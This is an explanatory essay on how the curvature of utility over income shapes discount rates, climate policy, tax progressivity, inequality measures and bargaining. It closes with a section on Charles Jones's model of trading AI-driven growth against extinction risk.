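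The government adopted that headline rate. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported that the Treasury presented the change as part of its plans to raise investment. The 3% rate is compatible with several values of η, since 2% came from weighing different kinds of evidence and not from the formula alone.

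At a discount rate of 3%, £1 million of benefits in 30 years is worth £412,000 today, compared with £356,000 at 3.5%. The proportional difference grows with time, and rates that fall for later years further raise the value of distant benefits. HM Treasury's old schedule fell to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75, so £1 million in a century was worth about £51,000. Under the schedule that Freeman and Groom recommended, it is worth about £78,000.

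In 2023 the American budget office estimated η for its income weights, but based its 2% discount rate on the interest that the government paid on its bonds. A regulator can therefore discount the future without estimating η, though those interest rates still depend on savers' own η and impatience. The office's 2003 text, which has since replaced the 2023 one, uses rates of 3% and 7%.

### Stern against Nordhaus

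The discount rate matters most for climate change, because much of the damage from today's emissions would come long after the spending needed to prevent it. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built one of the first models of climate and growth, objected that this conclusion depended on an extremely low discount rate.

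Stern set η at 1 and impatience at 0.1%. He thought it wrong to give people's well-being less weight because they are born later, and included the 0.1% only to account for the chance that humanity dies out. With growth of 1.3% a year, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus used η = 2 and impatience of 1.5% in his 2007 model. At 2% growth, these give a discount rate of 5.5%, roughly the return on capital he wanted the model to match.

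The table moves from Stern's assumptions to Nordhaus's one step at a time, and prices $1 million of climate damage a century away.

| Assumptions | Impatience | η | Growth | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| With Nordhaus's impatience | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| And his η | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| And 2% growth | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

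Stern would spend up to 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. In this order, impatience, η and growth each account for about a third of the gap in discount rates. Impatience accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 points in any order. But η and growth are multiplied together, so raising growth before η would attribute 0.7 points to growth and 2 points to η. If both men had assumed 2% growth, η would account for 59% of the gap and impatience for 41%.

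Stern and Nordhaus's disagreement about impatience is mostly moral. Stern asked how much future people ought to count, whereas Nordhaus asked what rate people reveal when they save and invest. An argument for Nordhaus's approach is that money spent on the climate could instead earn the market return for future generations. But a market return can't determine both impatience and η. At 2% growth, a return of 5.5% fits impatience of 1.5% with η = 2, impatience of 3.5% with log utility, or impatience of 0.1% with η = 2.7. Someone who accepts Stern's ethics and Nordhaus's returns has to accept η = 2.7, which makes an extra dollar at an income of $500 worth about 250,000 times as much as one at $50,000.

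Log utility also causes trouble for Stern. The economist Partha Dasgupta asked how much a society with his parameters ought to save. In a simple economy where capital earns a return R and nothing else produces income, consumption should grow at (R − δ)/η, and the share of income to save is that growth rate divided by R:

(R − δ) / (ηR).

If capital earns 4%, Stern's parameters imply saving 97.5% of income. Raising η to 2 lowers the figure to 49%, and raising it to 3 lowers it to 32.5%. No society has saved close to 97.5%, and few people think one should. The model exaggerates because it leaves out technical progress, which makes later generations richer without sacrifice by earlier ones. Still, the example shows why some critics who share Stern's view of impatience want a higher η. If we aren't impatient, the main reason not to impoverish ourselves for the future is that future people will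 be richer, and η determines how much weight that reason gets.

Nordhaus has since moved most of the way to Stern's parameters. DICE-2023, the latest version of his model, which he built with Lint Barrage, uses η = 0.95 and impatience of 0.1%. It also adds 2.5 points for risk, on the assumption that cutting emissions brings the largest benefits when the economy is doing well. With growth of 2%, the discount rate is 4.5%, and the $1 million of damage is worth about $12,000 today. Without the addition for risk, it would be worth $138,000. The largest remaining difference from Stern is about whether climate damage will be worst in a rich world or a poor one, and no longer about the value of money or our duties to future people.

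All these prices also assume that the people who suffer the damage have average incomes. Suppose instead that the damage falls on people who will have $5,000 a year, and that someone with $50,000 today would pay to prevent it. The victims are poorer than the payer despite a century of growth, so η raises the value of preventing the damage:

$1 million × (50,000/5,000)^η / (1 + δ)^100.

Stern's parameters now give about $9 million, and Nordhaus's 2007 parameters give about $23 million. Nordhaus chose his η to match returns on capital, not to compare rich and poor people, so he needn't accept the $23 million figure. But a higher η favours the present over the future only when the future people are richer than those who pay.

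### Catastrophes and the bottom of the curve

Future people might also be poorer because something goes badly wrong. Suppose that each year there is a probability p that consumption will fall permanently to a fraction b of its level. An extra dollar would then be worth more, so the discount rate falls by

p × (b^(−η) − 1).

Under log utility, a 1% yearly chance of losing 30% of consumption lowers the discount rate by 0.43 percentage points, about the size of Freeman and Groom's adjustment for disasters. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing 99% lowers it by 9.9 points. That would make the rate negative in all the examples above, so a dollar in the future would be worth more than a dollar today.

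In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman extended this reasoning to catastrophic climate change in a result he called the dismal theorem. We have only limited evidence about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, so we can't rule out extreme outcomes. With isoelastic utility, marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and Weitzman argued that the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly to offset this rise. The expected value of one more guaranteed dollar in the future is then infinite, and unlikely catastrophes dominate the calculation.

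A simplified example, far gloomier than any forecast, shows how this happens. Suppose consumption a century from now has a 1/2 chance of being half of today's, a 1/4 chance of being a quarter of today's, a 1/8 chance of being an eighth, and so on. Under log utility, an extra dollar in these cases is worth 2, 4 and 8 times as much as a dollar now. Leaving impatience aside, the expected value of a guaranteed future dollar is

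(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This has the same structure as the St Petersburg game, with the value of a dollar in place of Peter's prizes. In Weitzman's version, the probabilities fall so slowly that the sum is infinite for any η above zero.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange replied that the infinity applies only to an infinitely small transfer. Societies transfer more than a single dollar to the future, and each dollar that reaches people with almost nothing makes the next one less valuable. In the example, log utility implies a heavy but finite sacrifice: we should give up about 7% of our consumption to guarantee future people an extra 1% of today's level. The reply fails at η = 2, where expected utility is minus infinity without the guarantee and finite with it, so society should give up any amount short of everything for it.

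Another solution is to put a floor under consumption, so that every outcome worse than the floor ends at the floor, or to give the end of civilisation a finite value, as Weitzman considered. The answer then depends on where the floor is.

| Lowest possible consumption | Value of a guaranteed future dollar, η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandth of today's | 11 | 3,070 |
| About a millionth of today's | 21 | 3.1 million |

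With log utility, lowering the consumption floor by a factor of a thousand roughly doubles the answer, while at η = 2 it multiplies the answer by about a thousand. People who accept η = 2 on the evidence of ordinary saving are here applying it to consumption too low to survive on, where the curve's shape is an artifact of the formula.

Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires fat-tailed probabilities, utility that falls without limit, and a society that can't learn that a catastrophe is coming and act in time. He also pointed out that the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against asteroids and every other remote threat, and a society can't spend everything on each of them. Weitzman didn't recommend unlimited spending either. He took the infinite result as a warning that an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes may be leaving out most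 of what matters.

Freeman and Groom give a modest version of that warning in their review. For projects that pay off most in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend subtracting half a percentage point for risk instead of adding one point, which gives a discount rate of 1.5% rather than 3%. A benefit of £1 million in 30 years is then worth £640,000 today, compared with £412,000 for an ordinary project.

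## Taxes, transfers and fair division

Economists who oppose distributional weights often say that governments should help the poor through taxes instead. The falling value of an extra dollar has been part of arguments about taxation since the nineteenth century, long before anyone estimated η. At first these arguments were about how to share the cost of government fairly, and making incomes more equal was a separate matter.

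### Equal sacrifice

John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that a fair tax demands an equal sacrifice from everyone. If a sacrifice is a loss of utility, a person with income y should pay a tax t such that

u(y) − u(y − t) = c,

where c is the same for everyone. Under log utility the left side equals ln(y/(y − t)), so two people lose the same utility only if they keep the same fraction of their incomes. Solving for the tax gives

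t = (1 − e^(−c)) × y,

which is a flat tax. A sacrifice of 0.22 log units, for instance, means a tax of 20% whether someone earns $10,000 or $10 million.

Other utility curves lead to different tax schedules. The table shows the tax rates at which everyone makes the same sacrifice as a person who earns $50,000 and pays 20%.

| Yearly income | η = 0.5 | η = 1 (log) | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
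| $10,000 | 42% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| $25,000 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| $50,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $100,000 | 14% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| $500,000 | 7% | 20% | 47% | 71% |

Rates rise with income if η is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. Richer people pay more dollars in every column, so falling marginal utility is enough to justify a larger tax bill for the rich, but not a higher rate. At η = 0 everyone would pay $10,000, which is all the poorest person in the table has.

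Young (1986), in *Progressive Taxation and the Equal Sacrifice Principle*, proved a converse. If taxes are never negative, rates never fall as income rises, and only relative incomes matter, so that inflation doesn't change anyone's share of the burden, then equal sacrifice requires an isoelastic utility curve with η of at least 1. A flat tax requires logarithmic utility. The American and West German tax schedules of the time implied an η of about 1.65 to 1.75, slightly above what Groom and Maddison later inferred from British income tax. Both estimates assume that legislators wanted to equalize sacrifice, but they may have been trying to raise revenue or win votes.

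The utility curves that justify rising tax rates also cap how much anyone can keep, which is an awkward result. In the η = 2 column, nobody keeps more than $200,000, however much they earn. Utility has a ceiling, so an extra million adds almost nothing to a billionaire's utility, and losing it is almost no sacrifice. At η = 1.5 the cap is about $3.6 million.

The Dutch economist A. J. Cohen Stuart had proposed a different reading of equal sacrifice in 1889, in which everyone gives up the same percentage of their utility. He combined it with log utility measured from a subsistence income s, below which utility is negative. If everyone gives up a fraction r of their utility, the tax rate is

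1 − (s/y)^r.

With subsistence income s at $10,000 and the share of utility given up r at 10%, the tax rate is 15% on an income of $50,000, 21% on $100,000 and 32% on $500,000. Logarithmic utility can therefore support either a flat tax or a progressive one, depending on whether fairness requires equal losses of utility or equal percentage losses. Cohen Stuart's version also needs an exact figure for subsistence, which Young thought was its most disturbing feature. Lowering s to $5,000 raises the rate on $100,000 from 21% to 26%.

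### Redistribution through a leaky bucket

Equal sacrifice starts from people's pre-tax incomes. A utilitarian asks which distribution of income produces the most total utility, and gives the existing one no special standing.

Suppose one person has $100,000 and another has $25,000, their combined money is fixed, and both have the same utility curve. Moving a dollar from the richer person to the poorer one raises their total utility as long as the richer person still has more, so the best division is $62,500 each. The same division is best whether η is 0.1 or 10, so the argument doesn't require utility to be logarithmic.

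It starts to matter when transfers are costly. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution in 1975 to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. As Kaplow (2008), in *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*, puts it, if a dollar is worth twice as much to the recipient as to the taxpayer, the transfer is worthwhile as long as less than half of it leaks away. For the first dollar that moves from $100,000 to $25,000, the largest tolerable loss is

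1 − (25,000/100,000)^η,

or 75% under log utility. As the incomes draw closer together, the tolerable loss shrinks. The last column shows the largest acceptable loss if the government takes $50,000 from the richer person in one go.

| η | First dollar | $50,000 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 24% |
| 1 (log) | 75% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 70% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |

The log answer in the last column is easy to check. Taking $50,000 halves the richer person's income, so the poorer person's income has to double, which requires $25,000.

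Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025) warn in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* that the way economists present such choices can influence which η people find reasonable. Many people would object to wasting three-quarters of a transfer but not to taking 20% from someone on $100,000 to give a 20% raise to someone on $25,000. Yet the second policy also wastes three-quarters, because it takes $20,000 and delivers $5,000. Log utility rejects it, because 0.8 × 1.2 is less than 1, while η = 2 supports it. In two surveys that Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite, respondents' choices between distributions implied an average η of about 3, at which it is worth taking $8 from someone to give $1 to a person half as rich. Those answers probably reflect a concern for equality as well as beliefs about the value of money.

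Fleurbaey and Zambrano also propose a harder test. Ana and Ben each have $50,000, and Ben's income can grow without limit if Ana gives up some of hers. Log utility allows Ana's income to fall to $500 if Ben's reaches $5 million, and to $5 if his reaches $500 million. If η is 1 or less, her income has no floor. If η is above 1, she always keeps at least a fraction 2^(1/(1−η)) of her income, which is a quarter at η = 1.5, half at η = 2 and 71% at η = 3. Fleurbaey and Zambrano find it hard to defend reducing Ana to nothing for the sake of a billionaire, and conclude that η should be above 1.

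Someone who wants to keep the logarithm can apply it only to income above subsistence. No gain to Ben could then justify pushing Ana below that line. The change also makes larger leaks acceptable. If subsistence is $10,000, the people with incomes of $100,000 and $25,000 have $90,000 and $15,000 above it, and the tolerable loss on the first dollar transferred rises from 75% to 83%.

### Incentives and the top tax rate

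Much of the leak comes from people who work less, or report less income, when taxes rise. But Christiano (2019), in *Flat taxes are neutral under log utility*, points out that a flat tax leaves the incentive to work unchanged under log utility. For someone who lives entirely on their earnings, a flat tax acts like a wage cut, and hours don't respond to wages when η is 1.

Income taxes usually take more from the last dollar than from the average one, which weakens the incentive to work. Under log utility, the incentive falls to (1 − marginal rate)/(1 − average rate) of its untaxed level. For an American on $200,000, Christiano put the marginal rate of federal tax at 35% and the average rate at 22%, which leaves 83% of the incentive. Returning the money as cash grants has a larger effect, because people then have an income without working. Someone who pays a 50% tax and receives a grant of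 the same amount has the same income as before, but gains only half as much from another hour of work.

In *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, Diamond and Saez (2011) show how to weigh such responses when choosing the tax rate for the top 1% of American earners, who had incomes above about $400,000 and averaged about $1.2 million. Let τ be the top rate and e the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. Let g be the value of a dollar left with a top earner, relative to a dollar of government revenue.

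Raising the top rate by one percentage point would take $8,000 from the average top earner, which is 1% of the $800,000 above the threshold. After subtracting the harm to the taxpayer, the gain is (1 − g) × $8,000. But incomes fall in response, and the government loses the tax it would have collected on them. At the best rate the two effects balance:

(1 − g) × 800,000 = e × 1,200,000 × τ/(1 − τ).

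Writing a for the ratio of 1,200,000 to 800,000, which is 1.5, and solving for τ gives

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e).

The utility curve affects the result only through g. Suppose a dollar of revenue does as much good as an extra dollar for someone earning $50,000, and the average top earner earns $1.36 million, which is Diamond and Saez's figure for 2007.

| η | Weight g on a top earner's dollar | Best top rate if e = 0.25 | If e = 0.5 |
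|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 68% | 52% |
| 1 (log) | 0.037 | 72% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 73% | 57% |

If an extra dollar were worth the same at every income, there would be no reason to tax the rich more heavily than public services require. Once η reaches 1, raising it further changes the best top tax rate by about one percentage point, because an extra dollar is already worth so little to someone earning $1.36 million. Shaviro (2013), in *Tax policy colloquium week 5*, describes the resulting policy as almost pure revenue maximisation.

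Doubling e lowers the best rate by about 16 points, so most of the dispute is about how people respond to taxes. The Cato Institute's *Optimal Top Tax Rates* stresses that the 73% figure assumes an e of 0.25 and covers federal, state and sales taxes together, not just federal income tax. At the time, these taxes took about 42.5% of a top earner's last dollar. With an e of 0.17, the formula gives 80%. A post on the blog TheMoneyIllusion, *Saez and Diamond explain taxes in the Journal of Economic Propaganda*, objects that an e of 0.17 assumes a tax system without loopholes. Diamond and Saez answer that governments should close the loopholes. I agree, but a government that hasn't closed them should use the higher e.

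The utility curve has more influence on taxes for everyone else. At $100,000, a dollar has a weight of 0.71 if η is 0.5, 0.5 under log utility and 0.25 if η is 2. In *Optimal Income Taxes, Transfers and Inequality for an Atkinson-Based Social Welfare Function*, Sattinger (2017) calculated the best tax schedules for an imaginary economy. As he gave more priority to people with low utility and held revenue constant, marginal rates rose for all workers except those with the very lowest and highest wages.

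### The product of incomes

People who doubt that the sum of logarithms measures anyone's well-being can still use it as a rule of fairness. The sum of the logarithms of incomes equals the logarithm of their product, so the distribution with the largest sum is also the one with the largest product.

Take three people with incomes of 10, 40 and 160. The product is 64,000, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 40. Under the rule, this society is exactly as good as one in which all three people have 40, although its average income is 70. The economist Anthony Atkinson built a measure of inequality on this comparison in 1970. The Atkinson index is the share of total income that a society could give up without loss if it divided the rest equally:

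1 − 40/70 = 0.43.

| η | Equal income that is just as good | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 54.4 | 0.22 |
| 1 (log) | 40 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 0.67 |

Doubling every income leaves the index unchanged, so it measures only inequality. The equal income in the middle column measures how well a society is doing.

Under the product rule, a change that affects only two people is an improvement if it raises the product of their incomes. If one income doubles and the other halves, the product stays the same. Changing incomes of 10, 40 and 160 to 20, 40 and 80 is therefore neither better nor worse, although it reduces total income by a third. The same is true of changing them to 5, 40 and 320, which halves the poorest income and doubles the richest. An egalitarian will find the rule too harsh on the poorest person in the second case, and someone who cares mainly about growth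 will find it too generous to that person in the first.

### Bargains and shared networks

The same product appears in the theory of bargaining. In 1950 John Nash asked what agreement two reasonable people should reach if each can walk away. He proposed the one that maximises the product of their gains in utility over what they would have without a deal, and showed that only this solution satisfies four conditions. It leaves no other deal that both would prefer, treats people in identical positions identically, doesn't change when someone removes options the two wouldn't have chosen, and doesn't depend on the scale of either person's utility.

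The last condition makes Nash's product appealing because it removes the need to put people's utilities on a common scale. Multiplying one person's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best agreement stays the same. Maximizing the sum of utilities would instead give more to the person with the larger numbers.

The Nash bargaining solution rewards bargaining power. Suppose two partners can earn $120,000 together, while alone one would earn $20,000 and the other $40,000. If both value money in proportion to its amount, the solution splits the $60,000 gain equally, and they end with $50,000 and $70,000. Maximising the product of their incomes would instead give them $60,000 each, because that rule ignores what each could earn alone. If the first partner is more cautious and has square-root utility for gains, while the second still values money proportionally, the Nash solution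 gives the first only $20,000 of the gain. That is plausible as a prediction of how they would negotiate, but it is a poor account of what a cautious person deserves.

Engineers use the sum of logs to share capacity on communication networks, an approach they call proportional fairness. The mathematician Frank Kelly developed the idea in the 1990s. An allocation is proportionally fair if no feasible change would make the total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. Suppose a network has two links that each carry 12 megabits a second. Ann's data crosses both links, Bob's crosses only the first, and Carol's crosses only the second.

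| Rule | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Sum of logs | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Every megabit given to Ann takes one from Bob and one from Carol. Maximizing the sum of logs therefore gives her less than either of them, but always gives her some. The engineers need only a rule that users will accept and computers can apply, so they don't have to claim that the utility of an extra megabit is inversely proportional to a user's speed.

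### A rule without measured utility

Eden and Mota Freitas (2023), in *Income Anonymity*, derive the sum of logs from two principles that don't involve quantities of utility. Under the Pareto principle, a change in incomes and prices that leaves nobody better or worse off leaves society no better or worse off, and a change that benefits some people and harms nobody is an improvement. Under Income Anonymity, it doesn't matter who has which income when everyone faces the same prices.

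These principles can determine how much inequality to accept. In one example, Ann spends all her money on bread, Bob spends all of his on fuel, and each has $40.

1. The price of bread quadruples, and Ann's income rises to $160 to make up for it. Neither person is better or worse off, so by the Pareto principle society isn't either.
2. Ann and Bob swap incomes, so Ann has $40 and Bob has $160. By Income Anonymity this is just as good.
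3. Bread returns to its old price, and Ann's income falls to $10, which buys the same amount of bread as her $40 did. Bob keeps his $160. Again, neither is better or worse off.

Incomes of $10 and $160 must therefore be exactly as good as incomes of $40 each. Both pairs have a product of 1,600, and other price changes produce every other pair with that product.

The logarithm appears because Ann and Bob each spend a constant share of their income on each good, so a price rise costs each of them a constant percentage of their income. If tastes differed only by fixed amounts, with Ann always buying ten more units of fuel than Bob, a price rise would cost Ann a fixed sum more than Bob. The same three steps would then lead to adding up incomes, as if η were 0. If everyone has to buy the same basic necessities before their tastes affect what they buy, the rule becomes the sum of the logs of the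 income each person has left.

Eden and Mota Freitas used spending data from 5,549 single Americans to test which case is most realistic. At each level of total spending, they measured the gap between heavy and light spenders on housing, food, transport, health and entertainment. If the gap grows in proportion to the budget, the rule is logarithmic. Across 20 comparisons, a logarithm fitted most of the results well, an η of 0.9 fitted slightly better, and the plausible range was 0.6 to 1.2. The method assumes that rich people would spend as poor people do if they became poor. The data also exclude the lowest 5% and highest 10% of budgets, so they don't establish how to compare incomes as far apart as $500 and $50,000.

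The two principles contradict each other for some tastes. For example, if Ann would spend more than Bob on fuel when both are poor but less when both are rich, no ranking satisfies both principles. Eden and Mota Freitas admit that any large population probably includes such a pair, and treat their rule as an approximation for populations that nearly meet the conditions.

The result gives people who think fairness concerns resources rather than feelings a specific rule. But the rule's aversion to inequality comes entirely from spending patterns. If Americans' tastes differed only by fixed amounts, the same principles would rank a society with incomes of $10 and $70 equal to one with incomes of $40 each. People who find this absurd have a reason to reject one of the principles.

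### Unequal opportunity

A plain sum of logs ignores how people came to have their incomes. Two societies with the same incomes get the same score even if parents' wealth determines everything in one and nothing in the other. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, propose a measure that tells them apart. They divide the population into groups according to circumstances such as parental income, calculate the average utility U of each group, and combine the groups as

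V = −(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(−θU)),

where the average counts each group by its share of the population and θ measures aversion to unequal opportunity.

They show that utility has to be logarithmic if θ is above zero, more income is always better, and multiplying every income by the same number never changes the ranking of two societies. With logarithmic utility, doubling every income adds the same amount to each group's U, and so to V in every society, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With another isoelastic curve, doubling incomes would widen or narrow the gaps in utility between groups, and the ranking could change.

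Suppose half of the population has poor parents and a geometric mean income of 20, while the other half has rich parents and a geometric mean of 80. With no aversion to unequal opportunity (θ = 0), this society is as good as one in which everyone has 40. At θ = 1, that equivalent income falls to 32, and the group with poor parents receives 80% of the weight. The measure in effect applies η = 1 to inequality within each group and η = 1 + θ to inequality between groups.

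When Wienand and colleagues applied the measure to the United States, the ranking of generations and regions often depended on θ. Social mobility was substantially lower for people born in the 1960s than for those born in the 1950s, but with a low θ, welfare did not fall correspondingly. The logarithm comes from requiring that the ranking not depend on the general level of incomes, so it would still apply even if surveys showed that individual well-being followed a different curve.

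### The weights implicit in a market

DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, asks what sum of utilities a competitive market in effect maximises. If the market has no pollution or other side effects, no monopolies and well-informed buyers, no further trade can benefit one person without harming another, and some weighted sum of utilities is as high as possible.

To find the weights, imagine moving a little of any good from Ann to Bob. If the weighted sum is already at its maximum, the loss to Ann and the gain to Bob must cancel:

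Ann's weight × her marginal utility = Bob's weight × his marginal utility.

Both pay the same prices, so the same equation holds for a dollar of wealth. Each person's weight is therefore inversely proportional to their marginal utility of wealth. Under log utility marginal utility is one over wealth, so the weight is proportional to wealth, and the market outcome maximises

(Ann's wealth × Ann's log utility) + (Bob's wealth × Bob's log utility) + …

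If Ann has $500 and Bob has $50,000, Bob's utility counts 100 times as much as Ann's in the weighted sum. An extra dollar adds 100 times as much to Ann's utility as to Bob's, so a dollar counts the same for both, as in a government's unweighted cost-benefit analysis. At η = 2, Bob's utility would count 10,000 times as much as Ann's.

Nobody chose these weights. DeLong's result shows that efficiency alone can't justify a market outcome, because a market that started from a different distribution of wealth would be just as efficient with different weights. The result doesn't prove that a market outcome is unfair.

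### Comparing one person with another

In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction from a dollar than another does. If Bob got 100 times as much utility as Ann from each log unit, an extra dollar would benefit them equally despite the gap in their wealth. Walter Blum and Harry Kalven, two prominent critics of progressive taxation, relied on Robbins's argument in 1952, according to Lawsky's *On the Edge* (2011).

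John Harsanyi replied that people compare others' satisfactions all the time, by imagining themselves in another person's place with that person's tastes and upbringing. In 1953 he described an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility. With log utility, the observer would be indifferent between joining the society with incomes of 10, 40 and 160 and joining one where everybody has 40.

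In 1955 Harsanyi reached a similar rule without an observer. If individuals and society both satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This theorem is a strong argument for adding utilities up, but it doesn't determine the weights, so it leaves Robbins's question open. The observer approach answers that question by assuming that someone can accurately imagine being another person. The observer's choices also reflect both the value of money and dislike of risk, the same problem Hammitt raised about estimates from gambles.

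Another reply, which the economist Abba Lerner published in 1944, accepts that nobody can tell who has the larger capacity for satisfaction. Suppose one of two people gets twice as much utility as the other from every log unit. If officials knew which person that was, they would maximise total utility by giving that person two-thirds of the money. If they have no idea, the larger share is as likely to go to the wrong person as the right one, and the loss from guessing wrong exceeds the gain from guessing right, so an equal split has the highest expected total. The argument works only if comparisons between people have a true answer that nobody knows, and Robbins doubted that they have one.

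### Different needs and tastes

Sometimes officials do know who benefits more from money. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen objected that a utilitarian will then give less to people who are worse at turning money into well-being, so a disabled person, whose life is already harder, could also receive a smaller income. Whether this happens depends on how the disability affects the person's utility. Suppose two people with log utility share $100,000 and one of them is disabled.

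| Effect of the disability | Utility of income y | Disabled person's share |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar buys half as much of what matters | ln(y/2) | $50,000 |
| Equipment costs $20,000 | ln(y − 20,000) | $60,000 |
| Each gain in utility is half as large | ½ × ln y | $33,333 |

Under log utility, the disability in the first row subtracts a constant from utility and doesn't change the value of another dollar, so the disabled person is worse off but gets no compensation. At η = 2 they would receive about $58,600, and at η = 0.5 only $33,300. Sen's objection applies in full to the third row. The second row is closer to another of his examples, in which a disabled person has to pay for mobility that others get for free. In that case, the utilitarian division covers the cost of the equipment.

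The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a fair society devotes equal resources to each person's life, without measuring satisfaction at all, so someone who needs champagne to be happy has no claim to a bigger share. Eden and Mota Freitas draw on Dworkin to defend Income Anonymity, but they acknowledge that the principle is controversial when people have different needs. They also note that Dworkin conceded some unwanted preferences may call for compensation, as handicaps do. A sensible way to apply the sum of logs is therefore to subtract the cost of special needs from income first, as in the second row of the table, though someone still has to decide which costs are needs and which are tastes.

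### Whether marginal utility falls for everyone

Lawsky raises a more basic doubt about the claim that marginal utility falls. Legal scholars who write about taxes usually assume that it does, and support the assumption with intuition. One favourite example is the party that the publisher Malcolm Forbes gave in Morocco in 1989 for his seventieth birthday, which cost about $2 million. A dollar surely does more good when it buys bread, but we learn little from comparing a tycoon with someone who can't afford bread about people on $40,000 and $80,000, who pay and receive much of the money that a tax system redistributes.

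Some people's marginal utility may even rise over part of the income range. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed that marginal utility falls at low incomes, rises at middle incomes and falls again at high incomes, which would explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. Someone in the middle range might gain little from a small raise but a lot from a sum that would let them start a business. Adding up utilities could then favour taking money from several poorer people to give one richer person that sum. Lawsky suggests that a utilitarian who is uncomfortable with this could admit that falling marginal utility is a moral judgement and not a fact.

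That concession is less necessary than Lawsky implies. People may buy lottery tickets because they enjoy them or overestimate the odds, and average happiness ratings don't bend upward in the middle of the income range. A tax schedule applies to millions of people whose thresholds lie at different incomes, so the average value of an extra dollar can fall steadily even if it doesn't for some people. Lawsky's argument is still a reason not to treat any one person's place on the logarithmic curve as a measured fact.

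### Priority and entitlement

Prioritarians think that the sum of logs gives too little weight to the worse off. Kaplow shows that the extra weight they want may not increase redistribution much. Under log utility, an extra dollar does ten times as much for a person on $10,000 as for a person on $100,000. If we take the logarithm a second time and rank societies by the sum of ln(ln y), the ratio rises only to 12.5, because the two people's utilities, 9.2 and 11.5, are close.

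The small effect depends on measuring income in dollars. If we measure it in thousands of dollars, the utilities become 2.3 and 4.6 and the ratio rises to 20. In units of $10,000, the poorer person's utility is zero and the ratio is infinite. The unit doesn't affect utilitarian comparisons, but a prioritarian has to say which income corresponds to zero utility. If life is barely worth living at $5,000 a year, the ratio is 43. The evidence for η doesn't determine the zero-utility income, so two people who agree on the logarithm and on giving priority to the worse off can still disagree widely about taxes.

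Defenders of entitlement reject using the value of an extra dollar to decide how income should be taxed or redistributed. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people are entitled to whatever they acquired through fair work, trade and gifts, and that no pattern of incomes is just in itself. On this view, showing that a dollar would do more good elsewhere doesn't give anyone the right to take it, any more than it would for a kidney. In *Power and Market*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard also rejected equal sacrifice, calling it as untenable a standard of justice as "asking for equal slavery".

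This objection concerns what governments may do with money, not how much good the money does, so estimates of η can't refute it. A utilitarian can reply that taxes and property depend on the same laws, so nobody has a claim to their pre-tax income independent of the rules society chooses. Nozick did accept a minimal state with police and courts, and somebody has to pay for it. If everyone should lose the same amount of utility by paying, and utility is logarithmic, the tax should be flat.

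## Trading AI growth against the risk of extinction

Taxes and public projects usually change people's incomes within a range that others already live on. Some economists think advanced AI could raise everyone's income many times over, and many AI researchers think it could also kill everyone. Deciding how much of that risk to accept for faster growth requires a utility curve that covers incomes far above today's and includes the value of being alive.

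In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this choice. In the model, using AI raises growth in consumption per person to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% or 2% chance that humanity dies out. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. The only decision is how many years to use AI before switching it off. If humanity survives, consumption per person then stays permanently at the level it has reached.

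### When to stop

Let g be the growth rate and p the yearly risk of extinction. After T years of AI, humanity has survived with probability e^(−pT), and expected utility is

e^(−pT) × u(c),

where c is consumption at that point and death has a utility of zero. One more year adds about g × c × u′(c) through growth and costs p × u(c) through the risk of losing everything. It is worth continuing as long as

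u(c) / (c × u′(c)) ≤ g/p.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left. That is roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. At a yearly risk of 1%, g/p is 10, so AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. At 2%, g/p is 5, which is already below the American figure of six, so AI should stop at once whatever η is.

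Weighing AI growth against the risk of extinction requires a value for death, which comparisons between incomes do not. With η = 2, the isoelastic curve is −1/c plus a constant. Without the constant, utility would be negative at every income and everybody would be better off dead. Jones adds a constant ū, chosen so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's level. With today's consumption set to 1, the utility functions are 6 + ln c for log utility, 7 − 1/c for η = 2 and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for η = 3.

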